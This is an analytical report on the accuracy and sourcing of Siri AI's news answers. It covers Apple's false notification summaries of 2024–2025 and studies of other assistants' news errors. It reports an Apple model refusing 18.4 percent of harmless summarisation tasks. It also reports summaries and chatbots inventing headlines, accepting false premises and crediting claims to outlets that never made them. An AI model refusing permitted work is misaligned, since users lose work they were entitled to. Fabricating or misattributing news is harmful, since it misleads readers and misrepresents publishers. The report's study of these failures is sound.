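If so, Apple's statement was true of this answer only if it means that Siri AI links to some of the sources, not necessarily to all of them or even the main ones.

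### News around Boston

For Boston, Siri AI linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and the city's CBS and NBC stations. These were at least relevant outlets, since all three report on Boston every day. Scire does not list the stories that the answer included, so it is unclear how many a reader could have found on those homepages that afternoon.

A search for "Boston news" tends to return the homepages of Boston news organisations, and Siri AI may have linked to the top three results. A paywall could also explain the link to The Boston Globe, which charges for most of its journalism. If the Globe marks its articles as paywalled, which keeps their content out of Siri AI's answers, its homepage may be one of the few pages Siri AI can use. The paywall would not explain the links to the television stations, whose sites are generally free to read.

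None of the three is on Apple's list of partners. The list is incomplete, so one of them could have an unannounced agreement. The Associated Press, which is on the list, also covers Boston, but Siri AI did not link to it.

### The seven links together

The table sorts the links by the kind of page they opened and by their connection to the partners Apple named.

| Question | Linked page | Type of page | Work of a named partner? | On a named partner's site? |
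|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Florida news updates on Yahoo News | Syndicated copy | Yes (USA TODAY Co.) | No |
| Monday | DailyAI | Roundup | No | No |
| Weekend | The Profiler | Roundup | No | No |
| Weekend | Supply chain index | Press release | No | No |
| Boston | The Boston Globe | Homepage | No | No |
| Boston | CBS station | Homepage | No | No |
| Boston | NBC station | Homepage | No | No |

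Only one link led to a partner's work, and none led to a partner's own site. The first count may be slightly low, because local news sites often carry Associated Press stories and one of the Boston homepages may have featured some that day.

None of the seven links clearly led to an ordinary news article about a single event. Three opened homepages, and three opened pages that apparently collected several items. The seventh opened a press release, which had a single subject but was written by the organisation promoting the index. Pages that collect many items suit broad questions because they match many searches, but they are inconvenient for checking a fact.

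Siri AI named eight main stories in its Monday and weekend answers. If the Florida page covered the hurricane season and DailyAI covered both Amazon and Nvidia, three of the eight had a link to a page that mentioned them. This count is a rough guess based on web addresses, and it is more lenient than citation recall. The true number could be lower, or higher if The Profiler's roundup mentioned one of the weekend's main stories.

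Siri AI may have shown few links because the questions were about news. In June, Lara's question about office chairs produced a panel of a dozen review sites, while Scire's three news questions produced two or three links each. Apple changed the software between the two tests, so the comparison does not prove that Siri AI treats news differently, but it shows that the design allows more than three links.

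### Whether the answers were accurate

Scire does not explain what "reasonably well" means. The article mentions no factual errors, but it does not describe a fact-check and gives only the topics of the answers, not their individual statements. An experienced media journalist would probably have noticed a glaring mistake in the day's main news but could much more easily have missed a wrong number or an outdated detail.

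Naming the "top" stories also required Siri AI to rank events by importance, a judgment that fact-checking does not cover. A link can confirm that Amazon held a conference, but not that the conference was among the five most important events in the world that day. Scire did not assess the selection, and refers to the weekend's stories only as the ones Siri AI "identified" as the top three.

### Whether Siri AI was already using partner reporting

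Scire may have tested Siri AI before the publisher deals had any effect, so the test may not show their first results. In its announcement, Apple wrote that partner reporting "will be integrated" into responses, but also that the partnerships "allow" Siri AI to reference a broad set of news sources. It gave no starting date for any publisher. The Associated Press announced the same day that its news "is now available" through Siri AI. No other partner's start date is known.

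The software version could matter too. Apple's announcement gives iOS 27.2 as the minimum version for Siri AI on the iPhone, although the assistant had been publicly available since iOS 27 in September. If partner reporting works only with iOS 27.2 or later, a tester with an older version would not have seen it. Scire does not mention which version or device was used.

The single link to a partner's work does not show whether Siri AI got the article through the partnership. The USA TODAY Co. article was on Yahoo News, where Apple's crawler could have found it without any agreement. If Siri AI had obtained the article directly from USA TODAY Co. under the new deal, it would probably have linked to the company's own site, because Apple promised links to "the publisher's platform".

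The absence of links to the Associated Press is more interesting, since its news was supposedly available that day and it covers events like the Israeli talks. Its stories may not have reached Siri AI yet, the search may have ranked other pages higher, or Siri AI may have used the stories without linking to them. The last explanation would be the most serious for Apple, because it would contradict the company's statement about links, but nothing in the test favours it over the other two. Apple did not respond to Scire's request for comment.

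Outsiders could use exclusive stories to test whether a publisher's agreement is in effect. Suppose The Washington Post marks an investigation as paywalled, and the article contains a detail that has appeared nowhere else. If a tester asked Siri AI about the story within minutes of publication and received that detail, it would be good evidence that the Post's agreement was in effect, since Apple's crawler rules would otherwise have kept the article out. The tester would have to ask that soon because other outlets repeat exclusives within the hour.

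### How far the results generalise

Three answers are too few to estimate how often Siri AI's links fail. Scire found problems in all three, but if only half of all news answers had such problems, three out of three would still have them one time in eight. The lack of links to partners' sites is also weak evidence about how often Siri AI links to them. If a third of all links led to such sites, and each link were independent, seven links would include none about 6 percent of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because links within one answer come from the same search and are not independent.

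The choice of questions limits the results more than the number of questions does. All three were requests for a general roundup, which is a hard case for linking because each story in the answer needs its own source. Siri AI may link better when a question needs only one fact and one article, such as whether the Bank of England cut interest rates. It may also be less accurate on such questions, since they leave less room to avoid a difficult detail. Scire's test provides no evidence for either possibility.

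Scire also does not give the exact wording of the questions or say whether they were part of one conversation, in which an earlier question can affect a later answer. Apple's search can use a person's approximate location, so someone in Chicago might have received different links. Scire reports one answer to each question, but an assistant can answer differently when someone repeats a question.

These limits affect any estimate of a failure rate, but not the observation that Siri AI named three major stories and linked directly to none of them on the day Apple advertised its source links. One such answer is enough to show that users cannot count on finding a link for the main claim.

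### Other tests

A limited search found no other hands-on test of Siri AI's news answers from September to early December 2026, and no test of their factual accuracy. Such tests may exist, especially in the languages Apple added on October 26. GeekRadar's December 1 article discusses the same three questions and draws its own conclusions, but it relies entirely on Scire's results, so it is not independent confirmation.

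Siri AI was available to the public for eleven weeks before the announcement, and a tester could have recorded its answers to a set of news questions in that time. Without earlier tests, outsiders who want to evaluate the publisher deals have nothing to compare the December answers with.

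## The false news alerts from Apple Intelligence

Apple had used AI to rewrite the news before Siri AI, and outsiders documented some of the mistakes. Between November 2024 and January 2025, iPhone notification summaries showed false statements under the names of the BBC and The New York Times. Apple turned off the summaries for news apps in January 2025 and brought them back later that year with a warning. When Apple's talks with publishers became public in August 2026, MacRumors called the earlier episode an embarrassment and a reason for Apple to get the news right in Siri AI.

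### How the summaries worked

A news app alerts its users by sending a short text, usually a headline, to the phone's lock screen. Several alerts can pile up in an afternoon. Apple's feature replaced the pile with a single line:

1. The news organisation writes each alert, and its app sends it to the phone.
2. The phone groups recent alerts from the same app.
3. A language model rewrites the group as a few short phrases, separated by semicolons.
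4. The phone shows the result under the app's name and icon.

The model worked from the previews in the alerts rather than the full articles, so it could not use the article to clarify an ambiguous headline.

A summary can merge two separate stories into a false one. In an invented example, a newspaper sends the alerts "Ferry captain questioned over pier crash" and "Mayor resigns after expenses inquiry". A good summary would be "Ferry captain questioned; mayor resigns". But because the model composes new text, it could also produce "Ferry captain resigns after inquiry", which is false even though every word comes from the alerts.

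Summarizing even a single headline can change its meaning. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a summary about a "vaccine lawyer" who was helping to pick health officials. The original alert was about an anti-vaccine lawyer, so the summary reversed the lawyer's position by dropping "anti-".

The AI-written line appeared next to the publisher's logo, where the publisher's own headlines normally appear, and it read like a headline. The only sign of AI was a small icon showing an arrow and two lines of text, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. Readers who didn't recognise the icon would naturally assume the publisher had written the line.

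No editor checked the summaries before readers saw them. In December 2024, the software developer Simon Willison argued that it was irresponsible to leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. Willison (2024) understood that the phone itself produced them, using a small Apple model with three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Human review would have been difficult in this design because each phone summarised its owner's particular mix of alerts, so most people's summaries were probably unique.

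### The main false alerts

The table gives the publisher's own words where they are available and otherwise describes the story.

| Date | App | What the publisher reported | What the summary said |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2024 | The New York Times | The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister | "Netanyahu arrested" |
| December 2024 | BBC News | "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" (the start of a longer headline) | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" |
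| January 3, 2025 | BBC News | The darts player Luke Littler won his world championship semi-final | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
| January 3, 2025 | BBC Sport | A story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian tennis player | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |

Mangione is accused of murdering Brian Thompson, the head of an American health insurance company. The original headline, which appears in the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, also mentioned that Mangione was fighting extradition to New York. The model reduced the headline's 19 words to four and turned Thompson's shooting into Mangione shooting himself. Nobody outside Apple can say exactly why, but the phrase "CEO shooting suspect" may have contributed, because it strings nouns together without stating who shot whom.

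The Netanyahu summary wrongly described an arrest warrant as an arrest. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative website ProPublica, posted a screenshot of it. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot, and The New York Times declined to comment, so the evidence for this error is weaker than for those in the BBC's own alerts.

The Littler summary reached users hours before the final began. On the same day, a summary in the BBC Sport app correctly said that Littler would face Michael van Gerwen in the final, but then made the false statement about Nadal. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* does not say whether the original tennis alert mentioned Nadal, who is Spanish. If not, the name must have come from another alert or from the model's training.

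The rest of a false summary could be accurate. The phrases that followed the Mangione and Littler errors, on subjects such as South Korean politics and rising flu cases, matched the BBC's reporting. This probably made the errors more convincing, since a reader who already knew about the flu cases would have recognized that part as true.

Journalists and users also reported errors in summaries of news from other outlets, including Sky News, The Washington Post and The Daily Telegraph. Vibe 107.6's *Apple suspends AI-generated news summaries after criticism over misleading notifications* reports that one summary wrongly suggested that Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had changed his mind on inheritance tax. These cases show that the problem affected more than one publisher, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because people share screenshots of striking mistakes rather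 than correct summaries. Apple did not disclose how many complaints it had received through its feedback tool.

Some critics objected to summarizing headlines at all. Mantia (2025), in *AI Summaries*, pointed out that a headline is already a shortened article, so shortening it again removes context the publisher considered necessary. Mantia would have preferred the phone to show three headlines and cut each off where the space ran out. A truncated headline such as "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry…" is incomplete but not false, although truncation can also mislead. If a headline read "Littler wins PDC World Championship semi-final" and the phone cut off the last word, the reader would see the same false claim that Apple's model produced, though the ellipsis would at least show that text was missing.

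### The complaints and Apple's replies

On December 13, 2024, two days after the feature launched in Britain, the BBC reported that it had complained to Apple about the Mangione alert. A BBC spokesperson said audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name", including notifications. Apple declined to comment.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders went further and asked Apple to remove the feature. Vincent Berthier, head of its technology and journalism desk, said that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice." He also criticised the European Union's AI Act for not classifying AI systems that generate information as high-risk, according to Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature*.

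Apple first replied publicly on January 6, 2025, 24 days after the BBC reported its complaint and three days after the Littler and Nadal alerts. It said that the features were in beta, that it was continuously improving them, and that summaries were optional. It promised an update "in the coming weeks" that would make it clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. It also encouraged users to report any "unexpected" summary.

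The critics were not satisfied. Reporters Without Borders said a label "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to find out for themselves whether the information was true. Britain's National Union of Journalists asked Apple to remove the feature, and its general secretary, Laura Davison, said the public should not have to second-guess the news. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, called the product "clearly not ready". Sky News also raised concerns with Apple, according to Classic FM.

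Reporters Without Borders had a good argument about the label. Readers complained that the alerts were false and that they appeared to come from news organisations, and a label addresses only the second problem. Someone who knows that Apple's software wrote "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" won't blame the BBC, but still won't know whether the headline is true.

### Suspension and return

On January 16, 2025, ten days after its first reply, Apple removed summaries for news and entertainment apps from the test version of iOS 18.3, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). Other users lost them when they installed the finished update. An Apple spokesperson told the BBC that the summaries would be "temporarily unavailable" while the company worked on improvements. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* says that a mistaken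 summary of Washington Post alerts, reported by the paper's technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler, had appeared shortly before the removal.

Summaries continued for other apps, but Apple put the text in italics to distinguish it from ordinary alerts. Users could now turn summaries off for an app from the lock screen. People who switched the feature on saw a notice that mistakes "could misrepresent the meaning of the original notification", according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*.

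The BBC welcomed the pause. Berthier said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that, apart from human oversight, firms had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never produce made-up information.

News summaries returned on July 22, 2025, in the fourth test version of iOS 26, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Apple said it had improved them. Users had to choose whether to turn them on for news and entertainment apps, and the option carried a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider noted that no other category of apps had such a warning.

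Each news summary also had a permanent line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which summaries from other kinds of apps did not have. The first time a group of news alerts appeared, the phone let the user choose whether to continue summarising that app, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. Neither the permanent line nor the red warning corrects a false statement, but the line is more useful because the user sees the warning during set-up and may have forgotten it when a false alert arrives months later.

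Apple released iOS 26 to the public in mid-September 2025, returning news summaries to its finished software after about eight months. About a month later, Ryan Christoffel wrote in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* that a search for reports of new false news alerts had found none. Christoffel had noticed roughly one inaccurate summary a week across all apps in iOS 18 but could not remember any since the feature's return.

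This suggests an improvement, but it is one person's recollection. The lack of public complaints may also have other causes. The new line names Apple, so publishers have less reason to object, and AI mistakes were less novel by late 2025. That summer, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* still found summaries in the test version that ranged from funny to confusing.

### What later audits found

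The two audits below tested Apple's on-device model more systematically. They used Apple's tools for app developers and did not test real news alerts.

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, tested Apple's model for social bias using 900 short scenarios that were deliberately ambiguous about people. In 15 percent of them, the model's summary added a connection that was not in the text, and 72 percent of those additions followed a stereotype. A Google model about a third the size added connections in only 6 percent of cases, so small size alone does not explain the result.

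The organisation also tested sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, such as the invented example "The doctor called the nurse because she was late." In 77 percent of about 70,000 cases, the summary assigned the pronoun to one of the two. This resembles the Mangione error, in which the model also attributed an action to someone without support from the text. In a third test, with 200 generated news stories, summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53 percent of the time for white characters and more than 80 percent of the time for Hispanic or Asian characters. Each summary might be true by itself, but someone who read many of them would get a distorted picture of who appears in the news.

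As AppleInsider stressed, the researchers wrote the texts to be ambiguous, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. Most headlines state clearly who did what, though some, such as the Mangione headline, do not.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the model on more ordinary material, asking it to summarise 310 items, including emails and news. The model refused 18.4 percent of them, though all were harmless. The source text supported 86.2 percent of the summaries it did write, compared with between 68 and 81 percent for three other small models, which refused nothing.

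About one summary in seven therefore contained something its source did not support. If the rate were the same for alerts, someone who received three summaries a day would see about three unsupported ones a week, far more than Christoffel noticed even in iOS 18. The rate for alerts may well differ, because Apple uses a version of the model with extra training for summaries. Outside developers cannot access that version, so Pandey and colleagues tested only the general one. They also used another language model to judge the summaries. A second model agreed with it 88 percent of the time, but no person checked the results.

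The study also examined whether readers can notice a mistake. The researchers collected about 3,000 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, some right and some wrong, and compared 15 visible features such as length, readability and hedging. A program trained on those features scored 0.55 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These were answers to questions rather than summaries, but the false alerts were similarly hard to spot. "Netanyahu arrested" looks like any other headline, so the instruction to "verify information" does not help a reader decide which alerts to verify.

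The researchers reduced confident inventions from 75 percent to 3 percent by asking the model the same question several times and withholding the answer if the replies disagreed. This takes several times as much computing, and the model answers fewer questions. The method would also be harder to apply to summaries, because two correct summaries of the same alerts can use different words.

Both audits may already be out of date. According to *Apple Intelligence finally got smart* (Lane, 2026), Apple introduced new on-device models with iOS 27 in September 2026, and these now write the notification summaries. Lane, who wrote for a company that sells notification software, called the models a real improvement but gave no error rate for news.

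### How Siri AI differs

The false alerts are probably weak evidence that Siri AI's news answers are unreliable. Both features carry the same brand and use a language model to rewrite other people's reporting, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Notification summary | Siri AI news answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Alerts that one app has sent to the phone | Web pages and partner reporting, possibly from many publishers |
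| Model | Small model on the device | Apple lists Siri AI among features that rely on server models |
| What prompts the text | New alerts arrive | The user asks a question |
| Name on the text | The news app's | Siri's, with publishers listed as sources |
| Way to check it | Open the original alerts | Open the source links, if the answer has suitable ones |

The new design largely removes the fault that angered publishers most, because someone who asks Siri AI a question knows that an assistant is answering, and a false reply does not appear as a BBC headline. But Siri AI could still write "The BBC reports that Mangione has shot himself", or put a link to a BBC article under the same claim. Users who have heard about the partnerships might also assume that the BBC approves the answers.

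Siri AI also doesn't have to fit three stories into one line. A longer answer has room for words like "semi-final" and "warrant", and if the model receives the full article instead of an alert, its input should include which match Littler won. The larger server models should make fewer mistakes of this kind. These are good reasons to expect a lower error rate than in 2024.

Siri AI's design still does not rule out the kind of changes in meaning that the old alert summaries made. A summary could mix up only the few alerts in its group, but Siri AI has more material to mix up. For example, a search about one tennis player might return articles about two different players.

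A user's question can introduce a mistake that a summary could not. Someone who has seen a false rumour might ask, "Why did police arrest Netanyahu?" A good answer would correct the assumption, but a model may accept it and supply a reason. When Pandey and colleagues asked the on-device model 110 questions based on false assumptions, it confidently invented answers to 69 percent of them. That figure does not apply to Siri AI's server models, which also have search results to contradict the rumour, but it shows why a test of Siri AI should include such questions.

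A summary was in one way easier to check than a Siri AI answer, because the phone still had the original alerts and the summary had no other source. A reader could compare "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" with the BBC's headline in a few seconds. To check a Siri AI answer, the reader depends on the source links, which were missing for all three of the weekend's main stories in Scire's test.

Publishers may find it harder to discover mistakes in Siri AI's answers than in notification summaries. The BBC was able to respond to the false alerts because people shared screenshots with its name on them. A Siri AI answer is as private as an alert, and a user who notices an error is more likely to blame Apple than to tell the publisher. A year without a scandal would therefore be weaker evidence of accuracy for Siri AI than for notification summaries.

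If Apple does learn of a serious fault in Siri AI, it can probably correct it faster than it could correct the summaries. Users had to install a software update to get changes to the summaries, while Apple can replace a model on its own servers for everyone at once. Suspending news answers, as Apple suspended news summaries in January 2025, would be harder. Apple could switch off those summaries because each alert came from an app in a known category. Siri AI uses the same web search to answer questions about elections and eclipses, so Apple would first need a reliable way to recognise which questions are about news.

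The BBC, The Washington Post and the Telegraph, whose alerts Apple's software misrepresented, are now Apple's partners. They may have better access to the company than the BBC had in December 2024, when Apple did not publicly reply to its complaint for 24 days. They also have a commercial relationship to protect, which could make them slower to complain in public.

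## How often other AI assistants get the news wrong

Apple has not published an error rate for Siri AI's news answers, and Scire's test covered only three of them. The closest comparison is with other assistants, which researchers and journalists have tested on thousands of news questions. The newest tests are from 2026, but each used multiple-choice questions, an AI judge or no more than 30 questions. The largest set of answers graded by journalists is from 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models that produced those answers.

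### Questions about a single fact

The most favourable results come from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected each day's BBC News articles in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in those articles, such as the host city of a round of peace talks. Six chatbots then answered the questions with web search turned on.

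Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option 95.6 percent of the time, and three other chatbots also scored above 90 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85 percent, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, scored 69 percent.

Real users don't get five options to choose from, so these scores overstate how accurate the assistants are in normal use. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and average accuracy was 87 percent with them and about 71 percent without. BBC articles are also easy to find online, so questions about a small local paper's reporting would probably be harder.

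Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79 percent, compared with about 90 percent in the other languages. This was often because the chatbot found an English page instead of the Hindi article. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping reports gave 10 to 12 percent. The test counted the English figure as wrong even though it matched the chatbot's source, so some of the "errors" in this study are disagreements between sources. Siri AI does not work in Hindi. It does support French, and the chatbots' accuracy in French was within 2.4 points of English.

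### Longer answers

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in May 2026 on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events, again with web search available. Software split each answer into separate claims, and an AI judge decided whether each was true, searching the web for evidence when necessary.

The table compares the two studies. The companies had released newer versions by May, so the rows match companies rather than identical models.

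| Company | Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, February 2026 | Written answers with at least one false claim, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.0% (GPT-5) | 8.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Google | 6.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 24.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 9.6% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 41.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| xAI | 5.0% (Grok 4) | 42.9% (Grok 4.3) |

OpenAI had the worst result of the four in February and the best in May, while xAI went from best to worst. New versions may explain part of this, but the tests also reward different things. The May test counted an answer as faulty if it contained even one false claim, which penalises long answers. Grok 4.3's claims were false only slightly more often than Gemini's (3.6 percent against 3.1 percent), but Grok made 19 claims per answer on average and Gemini about 11, so many more of Grok's answers contained a mistake. If Siri AI writes short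 answers, it will do better on this measure than an assistant that writes long ones with the same rate of false claims.

The AI judge agreed only moderately with the human experts' final verdicts and tended to call too many claims false. The experts themselves often disagreed about whether a claim was false, usually because they differed over how strictly to read it. A senior fact-checker later reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, and found that the judge was right or had a reasonable point in 60 percent of them. The researchers estimate that roughly 85 percent of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, so the percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high.

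OpenAI's lead calls for some extra caution because the judge ran on two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-5.5. A model may miss the same mistakes when judging an answer as when writing one. The judge's web access reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Wilde and colleagues also scored the sources each model cited, giving some types more credit than others. Claude had the best source score and GPT-5.5 one of the lowest, although GPT-5.5 made far fewer false claims. The score did not measure whether a page supported the claim it accompanied. Even so, readers should not take respectable names in Siri AI's source panel as a sign that the answer is right.

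### Misleading questions and repeated questions

People's questions about the news often contain a small error. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a fact in their questions, chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 percent on the ordinary versions scored 19 to 70 percent. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the invented fact 64 percent of the time.

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got better results in August 2026 from questions they wrote around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda,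 NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood.

The two results are compatible. Journalists tend to investigate a prominent propaganda story and publish corrections, which a chatbot can find. Nobody publishes a correction when one user misremembers the date of a court hearing, so the chatbot has to detect the mismatch itself.

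Asking a question only once can also hide a problem. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political subjects. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent.

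### The broadcasters' study of 2025

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked 30 shared questions between May 24 and June 10, 2025, and 271 journalists graded the 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

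The journalists used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the sources given supported the claims
- separation of opinion from fact
- editorialization, meaning opinions or value judgements that the assistant had added and the source did not contain
- context, meaning enough background for a non-expert to understand the answer

For each criterion, evaluators recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answered "don't know". An issue was significant if it had a material effect on the answer.

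Overall, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. Significant sourcing issues were the most common, appearing in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had significant accuracy issues.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

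The four assistants were almost equally accurate, with significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of their answers. Gemini did much worse overall because of its sourcing. Quoting the 45 percent figure as the share of news answers that are false more than doubles the share that the study found to have significant accuracy issues.

The results also depended heavily on the question. 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A rising death toll causes the same problem as in the ferry example.

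The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study by mid-2026. The 2025 figures were still in use when the EBU called for AI regulation that July, for example in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### What counted as an error

On May 28, 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, although he had died on April 21 and Leo XIV had already succeeded him. The next sentence of the answer, about Francis's election in 2013, linked to an unrelated Wikipedia article about Yle. Copilot's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS also named Francis, even though it included the date of his death.

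The Canadian broadcaster CBC found a different fault, misattribution, when it asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini wrote that CBC News reports "highlight" the role of climate change and listed causes "according to CBC News". None of its five links went to CBC, and the one for the first claim went to an NPR page. CBC's journalists could not find the statements in their own reporting, except in interviews with experts. Climate change may well have contributed to the fires, but Gemini presented this as CBC's own view.

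Some of the errors were much smaller. After a British court quashed Peter Sullivan's murder conviction, ChatGPT wrote that the police had then reopened the investigation. The BBC article it cited reported that the police had started the new investigation while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist called the mistake "materially unfair" to the police because it implied that they had waited for the verdict.

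### The BBC's earlier test

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024 for *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025), published in February 2025. The BBC opened its website to the assistants and asked them to use its articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each subject graded the answers on criteria including accuracy, impartiality and representation of BBC content (Owen, 2025).

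Of the 362 English answers, 51 percent had significant issues and 31 percent had significant accuracy issues. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that Gemini had significant issues in more than 60 percent of its answers and Perplexity in just over 40 percent, with Copilot and ChatGPT in between. Nearly half of Gemini's answers and 27 percent of Copilot's had significant sourcing problems.

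The BBC's share of the 2025 study, 237 answers, can be roughly compared with its first round. The proportion of answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, a drop too large to be due to chance. This is a little surprising, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and only free versions in the second. The proportion with significant accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 percent, but with so few answers that difference could be due to chance.

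The second set of questions may also have been easier. With 22 broadcasters to coordinate, the organisers had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer of them were about developing stories.

### Criticisms of the broadcasters' studies

The broadcasters judged how assistants used their journalism, and they have a stake in the outcome. They want more control over their content, and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names kept the graders from favouring one company, but they could still have been suspicious of AI in general. The study also included no answers written by people, so it cannot show how many "significant issues" the same journalists would have found in a colleague's summary. But mistakes such as naming the wrong Pope do not depend on who does the grading.

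If the BBC tests Siri AI in future, it will be grading a company that it has a commercial agreement with.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem for the sourcing results. Each began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. Gemini credited a source incorrectly or unverifiably in 54 percent of its answers, often by naming the broadcaster mentioned in the question. No other assistant did so in more than 4 percent. The EBU suggests that the instruction may have caused this, because Gemini named the broadcaster without finding its articles. Without the instruction, Gemini might have made fewer false attributions, but it would still have had a problem with links, since 42 percent of its answers did not link to a specific page.

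In another way, the test may have been easier for the assistants than ordinary use. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites, but they removed the blocks while they collected the answers.

The study reasonably tested free versions, because it set out to measure what most people see, but its results are weak evidence about paid versions. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o during the test, and OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 by the time the report appeared in October 2025. The studies from 2026 used different questions and graders, so the difference between their error rates and the EBU's does not measure progress. But the high scores on same-day news in February 2026 make it unlikely that a fifth of current answers to simple questions contain a serious factual error.

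### Why Gemini's scores do not apply to Siri AI

The 76 percent figure is for the free Gemini app of mid-2025, which ran on a model called Gemini 2.5 Flash. It isn't a reliable forecast for Siri AI, even though Apple built Siri AI's models with Google, because those models came later and Apple customised them. Even an identical model could give different answers in Siri AI, because much of what the journalists graded depends on the product built around the model.

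Retrieval is probably the most important difference. Suzgun and colleagues classified about 1,500 errors and found that in 71.5 percent of them the chatbot had retrieved either nothing useful or a source with different details. Only 3.3 percent came from misreading the right source. With web search turned off, accuracy fell from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent. Siri AI uses Apple's own search service and will also have partner reporting, so it could find better pages than Gemini for some questions and worse ones for others. Neither the 76 percent nor Gemini 3 Flash's better result of 95.6 percent can therefore be used to predict how well Siri AI will do.

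The researchers point out that the model and search are not completely separate. The model may write the search query and choose among the results, so Siri AI could have inherited some of Gemini's strengths or weaknesses at that stage.

Each company also gives its model hidden instructions, such as when to admit uncertainty or how to credit a publisher. Wilde and colleagues instead told all four models to be accurate and concise and to say when they were unsure, so even their Gemini result may not match the Gemini app. Apple's own instructions could make the false credits to broadcasters more or less common.

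The way an assistant displays sources directly affects its sourcing score, because the EBU's graders marked down answers without links. Whether a link appears depends partly on the software that attaches it. Siri AI also failed to link its main stories in Scire's weekend answer, but this is not evidence that Gemini caused the fault, since Apple designed the source panel.

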